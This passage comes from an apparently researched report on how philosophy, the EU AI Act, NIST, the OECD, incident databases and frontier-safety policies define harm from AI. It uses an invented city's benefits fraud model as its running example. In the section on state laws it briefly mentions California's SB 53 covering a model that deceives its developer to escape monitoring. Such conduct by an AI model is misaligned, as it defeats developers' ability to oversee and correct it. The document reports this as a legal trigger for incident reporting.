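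They can also disagree about which alternatives belong in the model. In another of the paper's examples, an autonomous car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Under its rules, a driver needs ten seconds to take control, so it swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more badly, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. Claimants could make a similar argument against a city that considered suspending payments or closing the claim, but not giving a month's notice.

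*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action in place of a default utility. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly measures an AI system's expected harm by how much better things would have gone if it had made a baseline decision. This is convenient for engineers, who often have a standard procedure to compare with. But Beckers and colleagues object that someone who performs the default action can then never do harm, even a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. If the city's default action were to suspend everyone above the cut-off, its policy would be harmless by definition.

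Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. They describe a case involving a drowning soldier, in which an action causes an outcome worse than the default but intuitively isn't harmful. Both definitions still require choosing a baseline.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

These definitions concern harm to one person at a time. Beckers and colleagues doubt that we should always measure harm to many people by adding up individual harms weighted by their probability. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, raises the separate problem that this sum leaves out some harm.

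Smuha follows Feinberg's definition of harm, in which she includes the breach of a right. She distinguishes harms by whose interests they set back. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as Reid. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. HMRC's enquiries into eligible claimants in Northern Ireland are an example. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large.

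One of her examples is a biased facial recognition system, which harms the people of colour it misidentifies, individually and collectively. But everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Another example, close to the invented city, is officials relying on AI to apply legal rules, for instance when allocating welfare benefits. Many of the choices made in turning those rules into software are invisible, and the official who signs the decision may not know enough to judge whether it is justified. This makes it harder to hold officials accountable for the legality of their decisions, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit.

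Societal harm isn't the sum of individual losses. Suppose the city fully compensates all 600 honest people whom it suspends at a cut-off of 80. Their losses now add up to roughly zero, but if no official can tell whether the suspensions were lawful, everyone still lives under an administration that nobody can hold to the law. If 600 unrelated clerical errors had delayed the same payments instead, the individual losses would be the same as before compensation, but the damage to the rule of law would be much smaller.

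Smuha is concerned about this because EU law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices. These people may not know that an AI system has affected them, or may find the harm too small to be worth a lawsuit. They may also have consented in return for a personal benefit, without considering anyone else. She looks to environmental law for remedies that do not require people to prove they were personally harmed.

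The weak point is deciding what society's interests are. Bell could argue that undetected fraud is also a societal harm because it erodes the public's willingness to pay for welfare. The category does not settle their dispute, but under it neither can dismiss such effects just because no individual can quantify them.

A database's coding rules can exclude societal harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) assigns each AI incident to one layer, the first at which harm occurred. A wrong output that harms the person it concerns is coded as "capability", and harm is coded as "systemic" only if it exists solely in aggregate. A wrongful suspension would therefore be coded as a capability failure, and the layer code would not record its effect on the rule of law. Giving each incident a single code makes counting easier, but in Smuha's examples the individual and societal harms occur together.

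### Needs and preferences

A city that cannot help everyone at once might help the people in greatest need first. A resident may want money for a holiday and need money for rent, and most people think the need for rent gives the city a stronger reason to act quickly.

Some philosophers doubt that needs matter morally in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes Brian Barry's argument that every claim about need is incomplete until we know what the needed thing is for. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that is no reason to provide one. In Barry's view, only the purpose matters, and calling something a need adds nothing.

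David Wiggins replied that this is true only of instrumental needs. To say that someone has a categorical need for something already means that they must have it to avoid harm. We can sensibly ask what Mary needs a hat for, but it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Wiggins held that the needs with moral weight are vital ones, meaning that going without would be seriously bad, the need is hard to change, and almost nothing else could substitute for what is missing. Reid's need for rent money probably qualifies, unless he has savings.

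A preference can be strong without meeting any of these conditions, and people can need things they don't want or have never heard of. Shah doesn't know the supplement exists, so she has no preference for it, but she may need it.

This makes need depend on harm, and therefore on a baseline. The political philosopher David Miller counts people as harmed if they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society, so literacy is a need in a technologically advanced society but not in every society. If the city adopted this baseline, it could set d at that level, but it would still have to decide what a minimally decent life includes.

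One objection is that needs change with social expectations. Many people now regard internet access as a need, though they once saw it as a luxury, so a need may be only a desire that society now expects people to satisfy. Defenders of needs reply that a need is different from whatever satisfies it. People may always have needed some way to deal with the authorities, and when a city accepts claims only online, they need internet access to do so.

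Another objection to theories of need is that they are paternalistic. James Griffin imagined scholars who must choose between extending their library and buying exercise equipment. Exercise is closer to a need, but the scholars care more about the library, and it would be odd to insist on the equipment. The usual reply is that people can help decide what they need, and several theories require that they do.

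Len Doyal and Ian Gough proposed physical health and autonomy as the two universal basic needs, and derived more specific needs from them, including economic security. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, observes that relativists will hardly object to a theory so general that it states only basic goals, but that such a theory can do little to help policy-makers. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, warns against giving up on universal needs altogether, because people who defend cultural pluralism as a way to help humans flourish are arguing in a circle unless they can say what flourishing requires.

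### Who decides what people need

Fraser's *Fortunes of Feminism* takes Soper's observation further. Nearly everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter, which Fraser calls a thin need, but people disagree when asked, more "thickly", what homeless people need in order to have shelter. It could be permission to sleep beside a hot-air vent, a bed in a hostel or a permanent home, and a permanent home may in turn require rent subsidies, a job or day care. Each answer depends on assumptions about what else should stay the same, such as who owns the city's property.

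She concludes that politics is about interpreting needs as well as satisfying them. People struggle over whether a need is a public matter, then what would satisfy it, and then whether anyone will provide it. Shah's supplement exists because disabled people's extra costs became a public matter and somebody decided that a weekly payment would meet them. Accessible buses would have been a different interpretation of the same need. A theory that takes needs as given leaves out who had the authority to decide this, whose vocabulary they used and whether the people concerned took part on equal terms.

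Authorities can avoid a dispute over a need by presenting it as a private family matter or a technical problem for managers. HMRC's staff did something similar when they treated moving the payroll check as a staffing matter.

Fraser's *Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation* (1987) examines the American welfare system of the 1980s. Almost all its rules were neutral between men and women on paper. But unemployment insurance and similar programmes treated recipients as individual workers with rights, while programmes such as Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) treated them as members of households that lacked a male breadwinner. Women headed over 81% of the households on AFDC but made up only 38% of unemployment insurance claimants. The second group of programmes also involved far more surveillance. Both groups of programmes were based on the assumption that a normal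 family has a husband in paid work and a wife at home, although fewer than 15% of American families fitted that description.

If officials trained a fraud model on such a system's records, the data would include more information about mothers on household benefits than about unemployed men, because the system had monitored the mothers more closely. A view about what women need could then affect the model's scores even if nobody had written it down.

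The essay *On Nancy Fraser's "Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation"* (2020) objects that Fraser searches for hidden meanings instead of defending political values, and so leaves needs "without foundation". If all interpretations come from interested parties, it is unclear why anyone should prefer Osman's interpretation to Bell's. Fraser does give two tests in *The Struggle over Needs* (1989). Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if people reached it through a more democratic, equal and fair process, and if accepting it does not disadvantage some groups compared with others. She also wants to turn justified claims of need into social rights, because officials who give help on the basis of need alone tend to become paternalistic.

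These tests rely on democracy and equality, which are themselves value assumptions. The two can conflict, since a fair process can still overlook a small group. Fraser says they have to be balanced but gives no rule for doing so. Her argument best supports asking who interpreted a need before accepting a figure for how well a system meets it.

### Five views of a good life

A city can prevent harm and meet basic needs without helping anyone live well. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that questions about power, legitimacy and human flourishing do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Harm also depends on some view of what makes a life go well, because "better off" has no meaning without one. A reply to Hanna, also titled *Harm*, argues that the counterfactual account, which defines harm as being made worse off than one would otherwise have been, only appears neutral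 between such views.

In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Gavran Miloš (2026) sets out the standard theories of well-being. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they ultimately want, though some count only the desires people would have if they were well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

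Shah's case is awkward for hedonism and desire theories. Not knowing about the supplement causes her no pain, and she doesn't want something she has never heard of. A hedonist can answer that the money would have bought her some comfort, and a desire theorist that she would want it if she knew about it. An objective-list theorist can say directly that she lacks something good, but has to explain who decided what belongs on the list.

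Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which assesses well-being by what people are actually able to do and be. Sen argues for it on the grounds that the same resources do different things for different people. For example, a wheelchair user may need more money than a neighbour to get across the same city. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. Gavran Miloš sides with those who want a list, because it is hard to criticise bad ideas of well-being using an approach with no fixed content.

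On relational accounts, relationships are part of a good life as well as a means to one. The best-known example is Ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought often explained by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets it as valuing relationships in which people share a way of life and care for one another's well-being, though others interpret it differently.

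Suppose the city wants to prevent more cases like Shah's and considers three options. It could buy an AI agent that searches residents' records and claims whatever benefits they qualify for. It could use the same model as an adviser that explains the rules and drafts the forms but leaves the decisions to the resident. Or it could hire more staff for its benefits counter, where the queues are long but claimants know the clerks and help one another. In a trial, the agent causes the least worry and reaches the most people. Residents who use the adviser learn to spot and challenge mistakes. Most residents say they hate queuing and want to make their own decisions.

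| View of a good life | Agent | Adviser | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Desire-based | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Objective-list | 3rd | 1st or 2nd | 1st or 2nd |
| Capability | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Ubuntu, on Metz's reading | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

These rankings are plausible, but a defender of any view could argue for a different one. The objective-list ranking, for instance, depends on whether knowledge or friendship matters more. The desire-based and capability views give the same ranking for different reasons. If residents changed their minds and asked the city to handle everything, the agent would rank first on the desire-based view. The adviser could still rank first on the capability view, because residents who use it are better able to defend themselves against a mistake. It would not rank first for residents who cannot read well enough to use it.

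All five rankings use the same trial results. If the city reported that the agent "performed best", that would be a mixed claim, and the ranking would depend on which view of a good life the city had used to define performance.

Alexandrova suggests that the city may not need a single theory. She imagines a pregnant woman, Masha, who falls in the street. A passer-by who asks if she is all right wants to know whether she can walk. A close friend who asks the same question wants to hear about her abandoned PhD and her partner's insecure job. A social worker checks her savings. Each applies a different standard of well-being, and Alexandrova thinks each is using a different concept. Gavran Miloš, following Guy Fletcher and Jennifer Hawkins, replies that the emphasis changes with the context but the underlying concept stays the same. On either view, the city can reasonably judge a benefits service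 by whether people get their money and can correct mistakes, without deciding whether their lives as a whole are going well. But it has to say that it chose this standard, because someone who values the conversations at the counter will think it too narrow.

### What a neutral state may assume

Many liberal philosophers would be uneasy about letting a city choose between views of a good life. They hold that a state should not justify its rules by claiming that one way of living is better than another, because citizens disagree about this and all have to obey the rules. This principle usually restricts the reasons for a rule rather than its effects, since almost any rule makes some ways of life easier than others.

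A neutral framework can still assume a lot about what people need. John Rawls based his theory of justice on primary goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth". People can use these in almost any kind of life. For the same reason, a framework could assume that people need food, physical safety, equal treatment and a way to challenge official decisions. It could also protect some of Smuha's societal interests, such as the rule of law, because people with very different ideas of a good life depend on it.

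Neutrality restricts the reasons the city can give for its choice. It can choose the adviser on the grounds that anyone might have to challenge a mistake, but not on the grounds that self-reliance makes people nobler, although Adam Smith thought that nothing corrupts the mind as much as dependency. It can keep the counter open for people who cannot use the software, but not on the grounds that sociable people live better than solitary ones. Nussbaum tries to meet the demand for neutrality by asking governments to guarantee capabilities and leave people free not to use them.

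A defender of Ubuntu can object that this is not neutral, because a city that treats relationships as one option individuals may choose has already taken a view of what a person is. Liberals can reply that people who value community are free to build it, but the reply is weak if the city has just closed the place where they met. Critics have also argued that Rawls's list of primary goods is less even-handed than it looks. Sen pointed out that two people with the same primary goods can have very different needs, for example because one is disabled. Rawls later added access to medical care to the list but said little about serious disability.

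Neutrality also does not settle most of the disagreement between Bell and Osman. Bell could set the default utility at enough money for food and rent, and Osman could set it at everything the law entitles a claimant to. Neither would favour a particular way of life, but only Osman would conclude that the city had harmed Shah.

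## How laws, standards and company policies define harm

Beckers and colleagues could leave the choice of a default to whoever uses their definition of harm, but legislators have less freedom. A company that breaks a ban in the EU's AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it needs to know in advance what the ban covers. People who write laws, standards and company policies therefore have to decide whom a system can harm, which kinds of harm count, how bad the harm must be and who judges.

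### Broad aims and narrower rules in the EU AI Act

Recital 5 of the Act, in the Council of the European Union's text, defines harm broadly. It covers harm to public interests and fundamental rights that is "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but only the articles impose duties, and the Act's articles are narrower than this recital.

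The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the EU AI Act's 68 original definitions. They define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but they do not define harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added definitions of small and mid-sized companies but not of harm. Each article instead qualifies harm with its own adjective, such as "significant" or "serious".

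The ban on manipulation uses "significant". In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
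- This causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the invented city adds a chatbot that falsely tells suspended claimants that appeals take a year. Some give up on appealing and lose several weeks' income before they claim again. The chatbot has deceived them and changed their decision, so the case depends on whether the harm was significant.

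The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* can help officials assess harm. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes them as non-binding. They list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and suggest weighing the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, as well as the number and vulnerability of the people affected. Death, injury and the destruction of property are clearly serious enough to count, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally are not.

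A claimant's lost income falls in between. It looks more significant if she is disabled or already in debt, or if the chatbot misled thousands of people. The city could answer that she can claim again, and under the guidelines, short-term, reversible effects may matter less unless they occur often. The guidelines include no sum of money. Two national authorities could apply the same factors to the same chatbot and disagree without either misreading the law.

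In its guidelines, the European Commission asks authorities to consider harms in combination, for example when harassment causes distress that leads to insomnia and illness. This goes further than the severity scale that Gomez and colleagues tested, but the guidelines include no method for combining harms.

An earlier draft of the ban covered only "physical or psychological harm", according to *Identifying harm in manipulative artificial intelligence practices*. The final version also covers financial harm, which helps the claimant, but she may still lose her case because the harm has to be significant.

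A separate ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, protects only those who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It would probably cover someone living on benefits but not a recently widowed man with a good pension, although a chatbot might exploit him just as easily.

The guidelines also limit which causes count. A company is not responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee or control, such as a user who becomes depressed over events in their private life. It can be responsible for harm it did not intend, as in the Commission's example of a well-being chatbot that pushes a user to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. In terms of the causal models described earlier, the Commission is deciding which variables to include.

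The Act bans some practices without requiring regulators to show that anyone was harmed. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, and they may not infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

### High-risk systems and serious incidents

The Act does not ban most AI systems that affect people's lives, and for these it uses the area of use as a rough indicator of possible harm. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Essential services include public benefits, so the city's fraud model would almost certainly be high-risk, whether it suspended 300 people or 1,000. Companion chatbots are not listed as such, although the Commission's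 guidelines use one that makes users emotionally dependent as an example of psychological harm.

The company that provides a system makes the first judgement about its risk. If it concludes that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it avoids most of the duties. It must still document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as the fraud score.

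The July 2026 amendment gave providers a similar role for AI inside products such as medical devices. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent risks to health or safety, and the provider determines that purpose. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone.

The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for products. The European Union said it did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. In July the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

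Once a high-risk system is in use, its provider must report serious incidents. The European Commission's page defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
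- serious harm to property or the environment

The outcome about rights is the only one not qualified by a word like "serious". A minor breach of a data protection rule could therefore qualify, while a month without income might not. Reid, the claimant whose payment would have failed anyway, is in good health, and losing a benefit payment is not obviously harm to property, so his best argument would be that the city breached a right. This part of the definition is close to the view that harm is the violation of a right, while the rest concerns how badly off people end up.

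The four outcomes do not include societal harm, although recital 5 mentions it. The Act does define a "widespread infringement", but this must harm the collective interests of people in several member states. A system that wrongly suspended 100,000 claimants' benefits in one country would therefore not meet the definition, while one that affected far fewer people in three countries could.

In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Commission aims to match the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible. The guidance does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers report separately to the Commission's AI Office. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, expects the reporting duty for high-risk systems to start with the other postponed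 duties, in December 2027 and August 2028.

### How nudification became a prohibited harm

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. The EU's ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A second new ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

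Neither was in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, which was meant to simplify the Act. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced nude images of people without their consent, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the ban with the global outrage that followed. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, credits its own amendment in *AI omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, traces the first version to the member states' negotiating position in March 2026 and notes that Parliament added a similar ban at the same time. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May.

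The European Union justified the ban by describing non-consensual intimate material as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". It did not attach the "significant harm" condition that applies to manipulation. The ban depends on whether the woman in a picture explicitly consented, so a regulator does not need to prove that she lost her job or became ill, or even that she knows the picture exists. This approach is again close to the rights-based account of harm.

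The drafters limited the ban to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts, and changes that do not make an existing intimate image more explicit, such as a new background.

Michael McNamara, who helped negotiate the law for Parliament, gave a different reason for the ban. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, he said that the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women, with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them". By that reasoning, a realistic picture of a politician in her underwear can also be harmful, and so can one that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf. The law instead bases the ban on which body parts an image shows. This makes the law easier to apply and less likely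 to restrict satire or art, but it also assumes one view of which parts of the body are intimate.

Lawmakers also had to decide who is responsible. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such images. It also may not sell a general image generator that predictably produces them unless it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this, such as filtering requests and acting on reports of misuse. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it does so in order to produce such images. The Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home appears to fall outside this ban, though criminal law may apply.

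The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure. Article 112 of the Act already provides for regular reviews of the list of prohibited practices, and a review could have compared nudification with other harms that EDRi thinks still need attention. Lawmakers responding to a scandal prioritise harms that are visible and easy to explain. But the accelerated procedure allowed the ban to apply within a year of the outrage, and each month of delay would have meant more victims.

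### NIST's framework and the instruction to revise it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a much broader definition, partly because its framework is voluntary. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers negative effects on "individuals, groups, organizations, communities, society, the environment, and the planet", which it groups into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes lost economic opportunities, discrimination against a group and damage to democratic participation. Harm to organisations includes financial loss and damage to reputation. Ecosystems include the global financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment.

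The framework lets each organisation choose its own level of acceptable risk. The city would still be following the framework if it listed claimants' lost income as harm to people and a newspaper story about it as harm to an organisation, then put most of its effort into preventing the story.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House presented this as a way to protect free speech and American values. The concern about free speech is real, because calling a statement misinformation requires someone to judge what is true, and an official who does this can suppress legitimate opinions. But deleting the word is also a judgement, because companies that use the framework will no longer have a prompt to ask whether their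 systems spread falsehoods.

The effect of the deletions is hard to predict. NIST could remove "climate change" and keep "the environment, and the planet" as things that AI can harm. Its warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" might or might not count as a reference to equity. If NIST kept the general categories, a careful organisation could still use them to identify all the harms it does now, but a less careful one might look only for the specific examples that remain.

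NIST has not finished the revision, as far as its public notices show. It stated on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August its AI resource centre described a revised version as "in progress". Version 1.0 was still the published text more than a year after the instruction. Meanwhile, NIST continued to build on the framework, releasing a concept note in April 2026 on applying it to critical infrastructure.

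### Counting incidents

Definitions also determine how much harm AI seems to cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions used by the main public databases and several laws. The AI Incident Database, an independent collection, includes alleged harm and "near harm" to people, property or the environment. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if AI led to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, including those that protect workers and intellectual property.

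Suppose a software update makes the city's model give a score of 95 to all 900 claimants who moved house last year, and a clerk notices before any payments stop. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, this is one incident, because harm nearly happened. It is not an incident under the OECD's definition or a serious incident under the AI Act, though it could count as an OECD "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

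Now suppose that the clerk is ill and the city suspends all 900 payments. The OECD can count this too, most easily as a violation of the claimants' rights. The AI Act's definition applies if the city breached EU law that protects fundamental rights, or if a claimant's health was seriously harmed. Whether the same faulty update counts as an incident therefore depends on the definition used and on whether the clerk was at work.

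The number could also be much higher. If the fault returns the next month, that might be a second incident or a continuation of the first. If the supplier sold the model to 11 other cities, there might be one incident or 12, and someone who counts each person harmed might count 900 in this city alone. Sidhu and colleagues list these as unsolved problems. Until database editors settle them, a rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm, that people are reporting more of it, or that an editor has started splitting events into more incidents.

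Near misses are worth recording because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. However, a law that required companies to report every near miss could overwhelm regulators with minor errors, and there is no agreement on what counts as a near miss. The clerk's discovery clearly counts, but it is less clear whether it would count if a programmer fixed the same bug a week before the update.

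Reporting deadlines also rank harms. Under the AI Act, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. A failing electricity grid can endanger thousands within hours, so an early warning may save more lives, and the shorter deadline need not imply that the EU values infrastructure above people. However, the Act's list of deadlines does not give a reason for the order, and a bereaved family might reasonably ask for one.

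### Severe harm in company policies

The largest AI developers also have frontier-safety policies, which set out when a very capable model would be too dangerous to release or develop further without stronger safeguards. These policies set far higher thresholds than the AI Act does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracked model capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

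To join that list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm had to be either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude any harm that builds up slowly and that society could still reverse, however many people it affects. The requirement that a risk be measurable is understandable, because a company cannot test a model against a threshold it cannot measure. But it also makes ignoring unquantified risks, the problem that Orwat and colleagues describe, part of the policy.

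Developers classify persuasion and manipulation differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and dealt with it through its product usage rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm at scale. Both companies had access to much the same research, so their decisions probably differed partly because they had different views of what such a policy is for.

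Leaving 600 honest claimants without an income would not meet any of these thresholds. A company could reply that it has other policies for ordinary misuse, and that halting a model's release is too drastic a response to most harms. That is a reasonable defence of setting a high threshold for some safeguards, but it means the company reserves its most powerful safeguard for catastrophes. Many people who study AI's present harms dispute that priority.

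US states have taken a similar approach. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, these include deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developers lose control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act. An earlier version of the act used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

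The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Who or what can suffer harm | Kinds of harm | Threshold | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | The person, someone else or a group | Mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic | Significant, and at least reasonably likely | National authorities or the AI Office |
| AI Act, nudification ban | An identifiable person | Realistic intimate images | No explicit consent; for general tools, also inadequate safeguards | National authorities or the AI Office |
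| AI Act, high-risk list | People affected by uses in listed areas | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Use in a listed area, with exemptions | The provider first, then authorities |
| AI Act, serious incident | People, infrastructure, property, the environment | Harm to these, and breaches of rights | "Serious", except for breaches of rights | The provider reports and authorities check |
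| NIST framework 1.0 | People, organisations, ecosystems | Very broad, including lost reputation | None set | The organisation that uses it |
| OECD incident | People, communities, infrastructure, property, the environment | Harm to these, and breaches of certain rights | Harm has happened | The OECD's monitor, from news reports |
| AI Incident Database | People, property, the environment | Any | Alleged harm or near harm | The database's editors |
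| California's SB 53 | Mainly people | Death, injury and catastrophe | Harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | The developer reports to the state |
| OpenAI's 2025 policy | Populations and economies | Mass casualties and economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The company |

### The dispute over fixed categories

Some researchers would object to dividing harm into categories at all. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) criticises the lists of harms that developers use to test generative AI. It argues that harm depends on where and how people use a system, so developers cannot reliably predict it by testing a model in isolation. Researchers have written separate lists for language models, image generators and speech generators. The paper asks readers to imagine one list for each social setting instead.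 A list for welfare offices might begin with missed rent payments and include harms from paper forms as well as chatbots.

Berman and colleagues also argue that some harms have no common measure. Developers often try to make language models work equally well in every language, which for an Indigenous language can mean collecting more recordings and texts. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge and passing it on to their descendants than about access to the technology. Listing "unequal performance" and "loss of control over data" side by side in a taxonomy makes them look like harms that an engineer could trade off. Berman and colleagues think the communities should lead that decision.

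The remaining objection is that a taxonomy gives its writers the power to decide which harms deserve attention. Once other people adopt it as a standard, its assumptions become difficult to challenge. The paper compares this with cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy, which expresses the worth of a river or forest in money. It proposes setting up representative bodies first and letting affected communities use taxonomies as one source of information, but it does not work out how these bodies would operate.

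Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies adapt to risk categories. They may split a high-risk system into parts, rename it or pass the risk on to their customers, so that harm moves to where regulators are not looking. In the invented city, the supplier could rename its fraud score "advice for caseworkers" while managers still expected caseworkers to follow it. Paz argues from the general behaviour of complex systems. The working paper gives regulators a reason to look for such evasion but does not measure how common it is.

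Regulators and companies can fairly reply that nobody can comply with a rule against harm in general. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee complained that a definition of harm mentioned psychological and economic harm with "no calibration", and asked for a "test of material harm" (openparliament.ca). The EU said it defined the nudification ban so precisely partly to give companies clarity. Clear categories can also help victims. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can point to a specific ban without first persuading an official that her distress is significant.

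Sidhu and colleagues distinguish legal definitions from taxonomies, which resolves part of this dispute. Regulators eventually have to agree on one legal definition because it creates duties, but researchers can use several taxonomies at once because these only sort cases for analysis. The AI Incident Database hosts one taxonomy that classifies the technical causes of failures and another that separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. An analyst could correctly file the city's faulty update under software error in the first and financial loss in the second. Nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

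Berman and colleagues' criticism therefore applies more to a developer who uses one taxonomy to decide which harms matter everywhere than to a legislator who needs a definition for one rule. But legal definitions also contain judgements about context and power, as the nudification ban's treatment of headscarves shows. Fixed categories are easier to defend when affected people can get them changed, and the EU's scheduled reviews might be one way to do this. Under the Canadian witness's proposal, someone would still have to decide what counts as "material", and a company and a claimant might give very different answers.

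### From wording to enforcement

These texts do not establish how officials will apply them. The AI Office and national authorities began to enforce the AI Act only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A strict authority could treat three weeks without income as significant harm, while a lenient one could require a hospital admission. Decisions in actual cases will show which view prevails, and they may differ between countries.

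The wording of a voluntary framework is even weaker evidence. A company can adopt NIST's categories and fill in a document for each without changing a product, while a company that doesn't use the framework may test its systems carefully. Paz warns that organisations with large compliance departments may simply be better at looking safe. To check this, a researcher would have to compare the documents with the organisation's decisions, such as which releases it delayed and which complaints led it to change a model.

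Definitions also have no effect on harms that nobody notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, even though engineers were watching those services. A claimant whose payments are suspended may not know that a model scored her, and if she assumes her payment was lost in the post, the incident will not appear in any count.

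## What frameworks say about a good life and whose interests count

AI frameworks tend to focus more on preventing harm than on benefiting people. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. Sixty included a principle of avoiding harm, and 41 included one of doing good.

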